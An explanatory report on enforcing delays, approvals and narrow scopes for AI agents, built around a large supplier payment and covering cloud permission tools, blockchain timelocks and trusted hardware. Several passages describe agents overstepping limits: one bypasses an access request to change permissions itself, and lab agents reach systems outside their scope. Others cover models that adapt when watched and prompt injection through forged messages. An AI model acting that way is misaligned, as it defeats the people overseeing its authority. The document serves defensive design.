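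4. **Grant.** The service adds the role to the agent's account for a limited time. The longest possible grant is seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, but an hour would be ample here.
5. **Expiry.** The service removes the role when the time is up. The agent can also give it back sooner.
6. **Log.** The service records the request, the decisions and the grant.

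A request lapses if nobody answers it within 24 hours, so silence counts as refusal. That is too short for the supplier payment, because a request made on Monday at 9:00 would lapse halfway through the 48-hour review. Google allows grants to be scheduled up to seven days ahead, so the agent could schedule this one for Wednesday. But the agent would then choose its own start time, and the company would need another rule to refuse earlier start times.

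Conditions can limit the role to certain resources, but the bank still needs a token for this one payment. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a design in which an employee's confirmation lets the agent submit one specific request once before a deadline. He points to an existing standard, Rich Authorization Requests, for specifying a single action on a single resource.

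Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested narrower scopes on 600 task descriptions for a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed. He weighted each permission by its risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. However, 21% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, above the 10% that Noyan had set in advance as the most a company could accept. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. Narrow scope clearly reduces what a hijacked agent could use, but a company would need a quick way to restore permissions that were wrongly withheld.

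AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes an Amazon cloud service that authorizes one operation at a time instead of granting a role. The service covers a fixed list of sensitive operations. A set number of approvers must agree within 24 hours, and no response counts as a rejection. Changes to an active team need that team's approval, so an administrator cannot replace the approvers without its consent. AWS carries out the operation as soon as enough approvers agree, so the service does not impose a minimum wait.

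### Products with a built-in wait

Software teams use GitHub to store code and release it to live systems. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how a team can require both a reviewer's approval and a waiting period before a release. The wait can last from 1 minute to 30 days. The job that carries out the release can't read the passwords and keys stored for the live system until a reviewer approves it.

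The company could run the supplier payment as such a job and store the bank credential with GitHub. If the controller approved the job on Monday at noon, it would still wait until Wednesday. A team can list up to six reviewers, but any one of them can approve. By default, administrators can bypass the rules, and whoever starts a job can approve it if they are a listed reviewer. The company should change both defaults.

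Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a shorter wait, meant to stop a thief who has the phone and knows its passcode. Away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone changing the Apple Account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass the check again. During that hour, the owner can mark the phone as lost.

Turning off the protection also takes an hour when the device is away from those places. Without this rule, the thief would turn the protection off first. Likewise, if an administrator can cut the payment agent's timer from 2,880 minutes to 1 without waiting, the company effectively has a one-minute delay. A change that shortens the wait should take at least as long as the wait it replaces.

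The iPhone may also end the delay early when it reaches a familiar place. This is safe only if a thief would not be there, but a thief who is a colleague or relative might be. Owners can require the delay everywhere.

### Acting freely, notifying and asking

Requiring a grant for every lookup would make the agent useless. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers, in which agents take low-risk, reversible actions without asking, notify an operator of medium-risk actions as they proceed, and get approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The payment agent could look up an invoice, notify a clerk when it adds a note to a supplier's record, and ask before it changes bank details. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers.

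Fixed rules should sort actions into these tiers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because a forged supplier message could lead the model to rate the payment as low-risk. The same guidance allows a reviewer to approve a routine pattern once for all future cases, but only within narrow limits. For example, "pay this supplier up to $5,000 at the account on file" could be acceptable, but approving "make payments" would remove review from all payments.

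The system has to keep a record of an action while it waits for approval. One AWS service for running agents ends a session after 15 minutes if the session blocks while it waits and so stops answering health checks. A durable workflow avoids this by storing its progress, so no agent has to keep running. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives the typical wait for such a workflow as months or years, so a 48-hour wait is well within its range. Its samples for an expense claim send a reminder after 4 hours, escalate after 24 hours and stop waiting after 7 days.

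The timeout sample checks whether an approval arrived within the time limit and stops if none did. The basic sample processes the expense without this check. If the waiting function returns an empty answer when time runs out, as the timeout sample assumes, a workflow copied from the basic sample alone would pay the expense even though nobody replied. A developer should test what happens after a timeout before connecting a workflow to a bank.

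### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents that write and run software. Claude Code has named modes. Codex combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, with an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval. The table roughly matches Claude Code's modes to Codex's settings, using Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

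| What happens without asking the user | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, but few changes | Manual | Read-only sandbox, with approval on request |
| Research and a written plan, with no edits to the code | Plan | Read-only sandbox |
| Edits inside the working folder | Accept edits | Workspace sandbox, with approval on request |
| Riskier actions that a second model has approved | Auto | Auto-review |
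| Only what the settings already allow | Don't ask | Any sandbox, with approval set to "never" |
| Almost anything | Bypass permissions | Full access, with no approvals |

In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode. In this mode, a second model blocks the agent from actions such as deploying to live systems, granting other accounts new access rights and approving its own code changes. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

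Codex normally starts with network access off. If the user turns on auto-review, a reviewer agent checks only the requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. It refuses those it rates as critical. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action does not run. In OpenAI's cloud version, the system can use configured secrets while it installs software, but it removes them before the agent starts work.

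A user can usually switch to a freer mode in seconds, so neither set of modes is a delay commitment. An employer can restrict the choice of modes, however. Administrators can disable Claude Code's auto and bypass modes, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration that allows only the read-only and workspace sandboxes.

A user can also tell Claude Code to wait for a review before releasing anything. The second model then treats this as a reason to block the release, even if Claude judges that the review has happened. But the second model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule that denies the action, because the program enforces such rules, whereas instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

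### A ladder for the payment agent

A company can grant an agent authority in stages over months as well as within a single task, much as AI developers stage access to whole models. The steps below are one possible sequence for a company with fifty supplier orders a week.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence and wait before this step | What sends it back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up invoices and supplier records, with access that ends with each task | The controller lists the records it needs; no wait | Attempts to read other records: access ends until someone investigates |
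| 2. Draft | Prepare changes of bank details and payment orders, but submit nothing | Two weeks at step 1 without such an attempt | A wrong payee, account or amount: back to step 1 |
| 3. Test system | Make the changes and payments in a copy with no real money | 300 drafts in a row that a clerk has checked and found correct, about six weeks | Paying a planted forgery, or trying to reach the real system: back to step 2 |
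| 4. Production | Change one supplier's details and make one payment, with a token for that order | 60 planted forgeries, all caught; then, for every new account, the 48-hour review and two approvals | Any action outside the token, or a new model, tool or set of instructions: back to step 3 |

An agent that got one draft in a hundred wrong would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without an error. Those drafts are mostly ordinary invoices, so they barely test whether the agent catches forgeries. Because forgeries are rare, the company has to plant some in the test system. If the agent catches all 60 planted forgeries, the company can be about as confident that the agent misses fewer than one in twenty. That isn't enough assurance to drop the controller's review with $250,000 at stake, so the review stays at the top step.

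Even at step 4, the agent has no standing authority to pay. The token it receives on Wednesday at 9:00 covers only this supplier, this account and $250,000, and it expires within the hour. A promotion should also expire, for instance after 90 days, so that someone has to review the agent's record again. If the agent misuses its authority, it should be demoted automatically, because waiting for a meeting would leave it with that authority in the meantime. An agent that gets a new model goes back to the test system, because its record covers only the old model.

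### Credentials that remain after expiry

An expiry date ends only the permission it belongs to. If someone gave the agent a permanent payment role for a demonstration, the agent can still make payments after its temporary role expires. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* warns that removing a role takes time to spread through the system. Parkinson and colleagues add that the tools an agent uses may keep their own tokens.

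The company should look for old roles and keys before it relies on temporary ones. Every new credential should expire no later than the permission it was issued for. After a grant ends, the company should use the agent's account to repeat a harmless version of the request and confirm that the system refuses it.

### Small permissions that add up

If the agent may make payments below $10,000 without approval, it could send the full $250,000 to a new account in twenty-six payments. The payment system should therefore check both the amount of each payment and the total paid to each payee over a period.

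Permissions of different kinds can add up too. An agent might have permission to read messages from strangers, see confidential records and send something out. Each permission may be harmless alone, but together they allow a stranger's message to make the agent send confidential data or money out of the company. Parkinson and colleagues propose a ceiling under which no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change something. A session keeps each of these properties after the permission ends, because the agent may remember what it read.

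Below the ceiling, the agent pays for authority from a budget that refills over time. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent can hold a permission for 60 minutes divided by its weight, so write access lasts at most 20 minutes. The basic cost per minute is the sum of the weights multiplied by

1 / (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of the three forbidden properties that the session already has. One property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request whatever the agent has left to spend. Repeated requests cost extra, and the agent sees the prices in advance, so it has a reason to choose the less powerful tool.

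Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coding agent that follows instructions planted in a public message. The agent gains access to eight private code collections before its budget runs out. It then can't publish the code, even after its read access ends, because the session has handled private data. The researchers chose the parameters to show how the design works and have not tested the design with real agents.

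The supplier task needs all three properties because the agent reads an outside message, sees bank records and makes a payment, so the ceiling would forbid doing it in one session. Instead, the company could have one session read the message and draft the order. After the controller checks the account number by phone, a second session would receive only the approved order and pay it. This works only if the second session can't open the mailbox or the first session's notes.

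Noyan's test suggests that bans on certain combinations of permissions are hard to apply before a task starts. The bans added no measurable benefit when the task-by-task model was working. Without that model, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. He concludes that a system should enforce the bans while the agent works, with more finely divided permissions.

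### A second agent or account

Even if the payment agent has no authority to pay, it may be able to ask another agent that has it. It may also be able to approve someone else's access, a power that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) says ordinary permission reviews can miss. Google's service lets agents act as approvers, which is useful for checking that a request matches a ticket. But if two agents can approve each other's requests, the review no longer involves a person.

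*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes limiting which permissions an agent may pass on. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, helper agents share their parent's budget and inherit what its session has seen, so starting a helper does not reset the count. Claude Code checks a task before handing it to a helper, then checks the helper's actions and final report.

A rule against approving one's own request compares accounts, so it fails if the requester can use someone else's. In AWS's approval service, administrators of the identity system could impersonate approvers by resetting their credentials. AWS (2026) now emails each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes. This works only if nobody else can read the approver's mailbox. An agent that sorts the controller's mail could read her code, so for large payments it is better to require a tap on a physical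 passkey or a biometric check, as Vuppala suggests, because the agent cannot produce either.

Approvers also leave or stop responding, which tempts a company to lower the threshold or give someone a second account. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a test request every 90 days to find out who still responds.

### Good conduct during probation

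An agent may behave well at the lower permission steps and differently at the top. This can happen unintentionally, because real suppliers send stranger messages than the ones in a test. The agent may also recognize the test. Noyan argues for withholding credentials partly because researchers have found models that reason about oversight and adapt to it. Withholding a credential prevents the agent from misusing it, regardless of how good the agent's record looks.

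More testing helps only if the agent can't tell tests from real work. The company can plant forged requests among real ones and have the bank block payment on the forgeries. It can also keep limits on payment amounts, however good the agent's record is. Parkinson and colleagues would let an agent's owner consider making a permission permanent if the agent needs it repeatedly, but they stress that repeated use shows only that the agent needs the permission, not that holding it permanently is safe.

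### Routes that the policy does not cover

A policy restricts only the routes someone has listed. Vuppala describes a test in which an agent was supposed to request access to a dashboard. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. In 2026, agents at more than one AI lab reached systems outside their authorized scope.

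In Vuppala's design, the application refuses an agent's attempt to grant access because it can tell the agent from an administrator, and credential confinement keeps the credentials needed to grant access with a separate service. He recommends a trial before launch in which the agent has a genuine user, an urgent deadline and a chance to grant the access itself. The application should refuse and leave the user's permissions unchanged.

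## Public queues with a veto, and emergency overrides

An administrator can usually reconfigure a permission system or an approval gate, so the delay holds only as long as the administrator leaves it in place. No single person has that power over a public queue, which runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. A program called a timelock accepts a transaction, makes it public, and lets it run after a minimum delay unless someone with the right to object cancels it first. Blockchain projects use timelocks mainly to delay changes to their own software. Timelocks are the best-documented example of software enforcing a delay because their queues and failures are on public record.

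In this section, the company pays its suppliers in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Each supplier's payment address, which takes the place of a bank account number, is in a record on the same blockchain as the stablecoin.

### From queue to payment

Many projects reuse timelock programs published by the software company OpenZeppelin. In the version that OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes, the supplier payment would go through four steps:

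1. On Monday at 9:00 the agent schedules two operations, one to change the supplier's address and one to pay $250,000. The timelock identifies each operation by a hash of its contents.
2. Both operations are pending for 48 hours, and anyone can read them. If someone cancels one, the agent can schedule it again, but the 48 hours start over.
3. On Wednesday at 9:00 the operations become ready. They do not run by themselves, because programs on Ethereum, the blockchain for which OpenZeppelin wrote this version, act only when someone sends them a transaction.
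4. Someone with the right to execute submits the operations. The timelock runs each one only if it matches a scheduled entry, then marks it as done.

The company can give an operation a predecessor that must finish first, so the payment can wait for the change of address. It can also schedule the two as a batch, so that either both take effect or neither does. A random value called a salt distinguishes two otherwise identical monthly payments.

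In this version, a ready operation never expires. If everyone forgot about the payment, someone could still execute it a year later, when the supplier might have changed its address again. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer version for the Sui blockchain that adds a grace period of up to 60 days, after which nobody can execute the operation. For a payment the company expects to make on Wednesday morning, a grace period of an hour or two would be enough.

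| Role | Power | Holder in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Adds an operation to the queue | The agent and the treasurer |
| Canceller | Removes an operation before it runs | The controller and the internal auditor |
| Executor | Runs an operation after the wait | Anyone, or only the reviewers |
| Admin | Grants and removes roles | The timelock itself |

Who may execute a queued payment determines what happens if nobody responds. If anyone may execute it, the payment is released unless vetoed, so the agent can make it on Wednesday if nobody has cancelled it. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks*, a guide for projects that connect blockchains, usually recommends this arrangement because a valid operation can go ahead even if its proposer is offline. If only an account that needs both the controller's and the treasurer's signatures may execute it, the payment requires their approval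 as well as the wait, and it does not go ahead if either of them fails to respond. This setting is safer for a new account.

Credential confinement applies here too. The timelock must hold the money, and the agent must not have a key to any other wallet that can pay the supplier.

### Changing the delay through the delay

Shortening the wait should itself take as long as the wait, as with turning off the iPhone's theft protection. If a thief with an administrator's key queues a cut from 48 hours to zero, the cut takes effect only after 48 hours, so he can't pay himself any sooner than if he had queued the payment itself. After setup, OpenZeppelin's timelock for the Stellar blockchain therefore allows changes to the minimum delay only through the queue, according to its guide, *Timelock Controller*. In the Sui version, operations already in the queue keep their original wait, so a shorter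 minimum does not release them early.

Role changes need the same protection, because if a thief could make himself the only canceller, nobody else could stop him. OpenZeppelin lets an outside administrator assign roles without delay during setup but recommends giving up this power afterwards. Even if a proposal to shorten the delay looks like maintenance, a reviewer should treat it as seriously as the largest payment it could speed up.

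Maple's *Governor Timelock*, the documentation of a lending project, describes different delays for different functions. A change to a function's delay takes effect only after the old delay has passed. The company could likewise delay small payments to known addresses by an hour and changes of address by 48 hours. It would then have to check that no action with a one-hour delay can lead to one that should wait 48 hours.

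A payment program must also check which timelock sent an instruction. OpenZeppelin warns that if a program accepts any timelock, someone with the necessary roles could create their own with zero delay and use that instead. Tying the program to one timelock prevents this.

### Who may cancel

A veto is useful only if someone reads the queue in time. Hyperlane recommends a minimum delay of one day, monitoring of every timelock, and cancellers who can respond quickly. OpenZeppelin adds that a delay lets users who disagree with a decision leave the system before it takes effect. These users don't need a veto, but they do need notice and a way to withdraw their money.

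A canceller can also block legitimate operations. In the Ethereum version described above, every proposer may cancel any pending operation, and OpenZeppelin warns of a "proposer fight" in which one proposer keeps cancelling the operation that would remove him. Maple's *GovernorTimelock* avoids this by letting the canceller stop ordinary proposals but not role changes, so the canceller also can't cancel a change scheduled by a thief to give himself a role. The company could instead require two cancellers to stop a role change, so that neither could block their own removal alone.

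### More objection, longer wait

Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to earn rewards for helping to run that blockchain. The more its depositors object to a change in the service, the longer the change must wait. Holders of a token called LDO vote on changes, while depositors hold a different token, stETH, which represents their ether, so the voters could approve a change that harms the depositors. Under the rules in Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, depositors object by locking their stETH in an escrow program. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, the wait becomes at least 5 days, and it can rise to 45 days as they lock more.

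Lido's original proposal, *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, lengthens the wait in proportion to the objection. If the wait rises in a straight line from 5 days at 1% objection to 45 days at 10%, then at 4% it is 5 + 40 × (4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 18 days. At 10%, a "rage quit" follows, which blocks all such changes until the objectors have exchanged their stETH for ether and left. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that the exit begins when the objection period ends, after 45 days at most.

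This mechanism lets a small group delay a decision but not veto it permanently. Runtime Verification, a company that reviewed the design, proved an upper limit on how long an objection can last if it does not lead to a rage quit. Lido also places a small burden on objectors by requiring them to leave their tokens in escrow for at least five hours. Without any burden, an obstructive person could object to everything.

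The company could use a simpler version for its payments. One reviewer's objection could extend the wait from 48 hours to five days, and a second reviewer's objection could cancel the payment. A reviewer with doubts could get more time to decide whether the message was forged. The rule needs a limit on extensions, or one reviewer could postpone the payment forever.

### Changed code, borrowed votes and early signatures

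In May 2023 voters at Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, approved a proposal that its author presented as similar to an earlier one. After the vote, he replaced the approved program with another at the same address, which gave him enough votes to control the project's decisions. The voters had assumed that the code at an address could not change after they reviewed it. A standard timelock would not detect such a change, because its hash covers the program's address and inputs but not its code. It could detect the change if it also recorded a hash of the code and compared it at execution, just as an approval gate compares the payment order with the one the controller approved.

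At Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, a proposal normally took about a week, but a two-thirds majority could enact one after a single day. In April 2022 an attacker published a proposal, waited a day, and then borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency for the length of one transaction. The loan gave him the required majority, and Beanstalk lost about $180 million. A two-thirds majority was supposed to show broad support, but it doesn't if someone can briefly borrow the votes. Compound, a lending project, counts only votes that people already held when voting began, so a later loan adds none. Beanstalk's other weakness was that its emergency route could do everything the normal route could, including moving all the money, with less time for review.

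The largest recent case, at Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, involved no queue. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could authorize administrative changes. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an attacker tricked two of them into signing transactions that would hand over control of the exchange. Solana transactions normally expire within about 90 seconds of signing (Choudhury, *Inside the Drift Exploit*, 2026). The attacker's transactions used a durable nonce, a stored number that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone changes the number. The attacker could therefore collect the signatures in March and choose when to use them.

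On 27 March Drift replaced its council because a member was changing, which invalidated the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March he appeared to have obtained new ones. On 1 April at about 16:05 UTC he submitted the signed transactions and took control. He then made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, raised the withdrawal limits, and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) puts the loss at $295 million and gives 18:31 as the time the exchange paused its program, almost two and a half hours after the takeover. Two days after the attack, BlockSec had estimated the loss at $285 million.

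The new council had a delay of zero. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) reports that the change on 27 March removed an existing delay, and Choudhury describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours". BlockSec reports only that the delay was zero, and Drift's recovery updates do not mention an earlier one. It is therefore uncertain whether Drift removed a delay or never had one.

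Either way, a queue would probably have helped. The signed transactions would only have scheduled the transfer of control, and the three members who had not been tricked could have seen and cancelled it. But the wait has to start when the operation becomes public. If the 48 hours had started when the members signed, they would have been over by 1 April, before anyone else knew about the transfer. The company should likewise start the wait when the payment enters the queue, not when the controller signs.

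Drift's *Incident Recovery Update* promises timelocks on all critical administrative actions, alerts about unusual proposals, and a ban on durable nonces for signers. Signers will also have to check each transaction outside the program they use to sign it. Without durable nonces, signatures expire before an attacker can save them for later use. The timelocks give others a chance to stop an action that a signer has just been tricked into approving.

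A delay at Wormhole, a separate project that moves assets between blockchains, held up two of the attacker's transfers of stolen money until late July. At the prices in Drift's list of losses, the two transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the total.

### A repair that had to wait

Compound had the opposite problem in 2021. In September, voters enacted an upgrade with a fault that let some users claim far too many of the project's COMP tokens. The developers soon knew about the fault, but nobody could switch off the distribution, and a repair had to go through the same process as any other change. Before the repair took effect, someone used a public function to refill the faulty program with more COMP, worth tens of millions of dollars.

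The process had become longer only that spring. Tally (2021), a website that records such votes, lists an April proposal to add two days of analysis before each vote and lengthen the vote from 2.63 days to 3. With the two days that Compound's timelock required, the total rose from about four and a half days to seven. The analysis period was meant to give people time to check new programs for errors. In September the error got through the analysis period, which then also delayed the repair.

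A project can avoid this with an override, but Beanstalk's experience shows that some kinds of override are dangerous. The best argument for having none is that nobody can then be bribed, deceived or threatened into using one, just as the robbers at Great Barrington could get nothing from a cashier who could not open the vault. Users also know that no insider can change the rules without notice. But without an override, people keep losing money while a known fault remains unrepaired, and attackers may learn of the fault from the public queue before the repair takes effect.

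The choice is easier if stopping and releasing are separate powers. If someone had been able to stop Compound's distribution, the repair could have waited its seven days. An override that only stops things can do harm, for instance by preventing people from withdrawing money they need, but it cannot send the money to a thief, as an override that releases things early can.

### Fast to stop, slow to release

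The following rules would give the company both kinds of override for the supplier payment.

| | Stop | Release early |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The controller or the auditor alone | All three reviewers together |
| What it can do | Hold the queue or cancel one payment | Release one payment, identified by its hash |
| When it takes effect | Immediately | After a short wait of, say, two hours, with an alert to the finance director |
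| When it ends | After seven days, unless two reviewers renew it | If nobody uses it within an hour |
| Review afterwards | Was the alarm reasonable? | Was the supplier genuine, and could the payment have waited? |

An emergency pause needs an end date because whoever can impose it may be dishonest, mistaken or no longer reachable. A Lido committee could pause withdrawals once, for a set period long enough for voters to approve and carry out a response, and then lost the power until voters elected it again. A pause is of little use if it ends before a repair can take effect. At Compound in 2021, a three-day pause would have ended four days too early.

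The pause should also stop the countdown for everything in the queue. If a forged payment had ten hours left when the controller paused the queue, it should still have ten hours left when the pause ends. Otherwise the payment could become ready during the pause and go out as soon as the pause ended, before anyone had investigated.

Early release deserves more suspicion because its benefits are usually small. Suppose paying the supplier on Monday instead of Wednesday avoids a $2,500 late charge, while paying a forger loses the whole $250,000. Early release then loses money on average if more than one early payment in a hundred is forged. Forgeries are probably more common among urgent requests than among ordinary ones, because a forger has every reason to claim that the payment is urgent.

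Some emergencies require a quick change, such as installing a security patch in a system that cannot safely stop. Hyperlane advises against putting actions that must happen immediately in an incident behind a timelock. Designers can narrow that exception by agreeing in advance on a short list of emergency actions that only reduce risk, such as lowering a withdrawal limit. Everything else would go through the queue, including raising the limit again, since that was one of the changes the attacker made at Drift.

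### An agent with a wallet

Timelocks apply most directly to AI agents that control digital money. The company would put its funds in the timelock, set the minimum delay to two days (172,800 seconds), and give the agent only the right to propose payments. The agent could then propose a payment at any hour but could never make one immediately, even if an outsider had planted instructions to do so in a supplier's message.

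In the version that Hyperlane uses, the first proposers also become cancellers by default. Unless the company removes this right, the agent can cancel other people's payments and any operation that would take away its own role. The company also needs a second proposer, because otherwise only the agent could schedule its own removal.

Even if roles are assigned correctly, removing the agent takes 48 hours because role changes also go through the queue, and the agent can keep making proposals in the meantime. Suppose it resubmits a forged payment each time someone cancels it, and reviewers have a 99% chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The company can prevent this by placing a small program between the agent and the timelock. The program would hold the right to propose, limit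 how many payments the agent may have pending, and let the controller cut the agent off immediately.

The same queue can hold changes that an agent proposes to a shared system, such as new access rights or new settings for a lending program. The timelock checks that the operation matches the one in the queue, but not that the facts behind it are still true, so the company still needs an approval gate to check those facts.

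### When the queue is private

Most companies would put the supplier payment in an ordinary database instead of on a blockchain. They could copy the roles, the waiting period and the rule about changing the delay, but a database administrator might still be able to edit an entry, change the clock or delete the record of a cancellation. On a large blockchain, the administrator would need the operators of many independent computers to cooperate. A company can get part of this protection by sending a hash of each entry to an outside auditor as soon as the entry joins the queue. The auditor could later detect a changed entry but could not stop the payment.

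A private queue also has fewer readers. Strangers can inspect a public proposal and raise an alarm, and people with money in the system can withdraw their money. The supplier cannot see the company's database, so it cannot protect itself from a forged change of address. The company can make up for this by notifying the supplier at the contact details it had on file before the change, with a number to call if the change is wrong. The supplier can then object within the 48 hours, and it is the party most likely to recognize a forgery.

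A public queue would show competitors whom the company pays and how much. Publishing only a hash would hide this, but outsiders could then check that the order had not changed but not whether it was genuine. *Decentralized Privacy-preserving Timed Execution in Blockchain-based Smart Contract Platforms* uses a hash this way, putting it on the blockchain and leaving the inputs with trustees, who lose a deposit if someone proves that they revealed the inputs early. Hiding the inputs suits a sealed bid, but it removes the public review that makes a veto useful. For the supplier payment, the company would also have to give its reviewers the full order and rely on them to notice anything wrong.

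## Trusted hardware and trusted clocks

The administrator of a private payment queue can edit an entry or change the clock, and an outside auditor finds out only afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that shields the code and memory inside it from the machine's owner. If the program that enforces the 48-hour review runs in one, the administrator can still switch it off but should not be able to read its keys or change its rules.

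Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. All three encrypt the memory they protect. Before the company hands over a secret, it also needs to know which code is running in the trusted execution environment (TEE). It can check this through attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying that code.

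### From measurement to key release

Amazon's cloud offers a TEE called a Nitro Enclave, and Amazon's key service, KMS, can check the enclave's attestation. Suppose the company writes a small gate program to hold the bank credential and runs the agent on another machine. Using the process in AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the lock would work as follows:

1. **Measurement.** The company packs the gate program into an image file, and Amazon's tool computes hashes of the contents. If someone changes the wait in the code from 48 hours to 4, the hashes change.
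2. **Sealing.** The company encrypts the credential under a key that KMS controls. AWS stresses doing this before the data reaches the machine that hosts the enclave.
3. **Signed report.** The enclave asks the hypervisor, the software that runs Amazon's virtual machines, for an attestation document. The document contains the hashes and a public key from the enclave, and the hypervisor signs it.
4. **Policy check.** The gate program sends this document to KMS, which compares the hashes with those in the key's policy. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, a request without a valid document fails.
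5. **Key release.** KMS encrypts its answer with the enclave's public key, as AWS explains. The host machine passes the answer on but cannot read it.

These steps determine which program gets the key, but not when. Amazon's policies can include a date, so the company can have KMS refuse every request before Wednesday at 9:00. Alternatively, KMS can release the key on Monday, and the gate program can wait until Wednesday to use it. If someone breaks into the TEE, a date in the policy keeps the key from them until Wednesday. Without that date, they could take the key from the gate program on Monday. In either case, the gate program has to verify the reviewers' signatures on an order, because a key policy cannot.

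Each order then needs its own key or policy entry. Anyone who can edit the policy can remove the date, so the company should also delay such edits by 48 hours and deny the agent permission to make them.

A policy can also name the certificate that signed the image instead of the image's hash. The company could then update the gate program without changing the policy, but whoever holds the signing key could issue a version with no wait, so the hash is safer for a delay commitment. The policy must also never accept a hash of all zeros, because enclaves report that hash in debug mode, which exposes their output to the host.

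An attestation document could be a copy of an old one. The recipient can prevent this by supplying a nonce, a random number used once, for the enclave to include. AWS also limits how long the certificate behind each document is valid to three hours.

This lock protects the credential from the company's own administrators but not from Amazon, which runs both the hypervisor and KMS. With SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor's maker, rather than Amazon, vouches for the attestation report, and the hardware is meant to keep out the cloud provider too.

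In Microsoft's Azure cloud, an attestation service checks the TEE's report and issues a token, which a key vault compares with a policy. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an SEV-SNP virtual machine that meets Azure's standards, but does not specify which program it must run. A company that copied the policy unchanged would be relying on the caller's other permissions to keep the wrong program from getting the key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, a condition compares a claim in the token with a set value. The policy can't look up whether the controller has approved the payment, so the approved program must check this.

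### Withholding a model on a GPU

The company could also withhold the agent's model. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has sold GPUs with a confidential computing mode since the H100. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with a protected virtual machine and issues an attestation report of its own. A key service could check both reports on Wednesday and then release the key that decrypts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. These parts are all on sale, but nobody appears to have combined them to enforce a review.

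The key service must make sure both reports come from the same computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a stolen Intel attestation key and a GPU report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's check. The two applications they tested were running without TEE protection.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers have proposed building a lock into the AI chip. The chip would stop working by default unless it regularly received a new licence signed by a regulator, who could withhold the licence until a review was complete. Because the lock would affect everything the chip does, it is suitable for delaying a large training run but not a single payment.

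In 2024 James Petrie published a design that chipmakers could deliver as an update to firmware, the software built into a device. It works only on chips that accept only signed firmware, refuse to return to older versions, and have secure permanent memory. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 already had these features. He acknowledged physical attacks could defeat the design, but thought they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

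AI chips that stop without a regulator's licence remain a proposal, and no maker appears to sell one. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines does slow down if it cannot obtain a licence from a server, but the purpose is to make customers pay. In 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in chips, arguing that attackers would exploit them. The objection has some force, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license every chip, and an outage at the regulator could stop them all.

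A licence can cover a fixed number of operations, which the chip can count without a clock. But the supplier payment has to wait 48 hours of real time, which the chip can't measure by counting operations.

### Where the time comes from

A program in a TEE often gets the time from the host, and a hostile host can open the lock early by reporting a time later than the real one. The table compares other time sources, and its last column shows who could make each one report a later time.

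| Source | Precision | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Network time without authentication | Usually hundredths of a second or better | Anyone who can alter the traffic, including the host |
| Network time with authentication | The same, if nobody delays the messages | The time server's operator |
| Signed time from several servers | Seconds | Operators of most of the servers the program asks |
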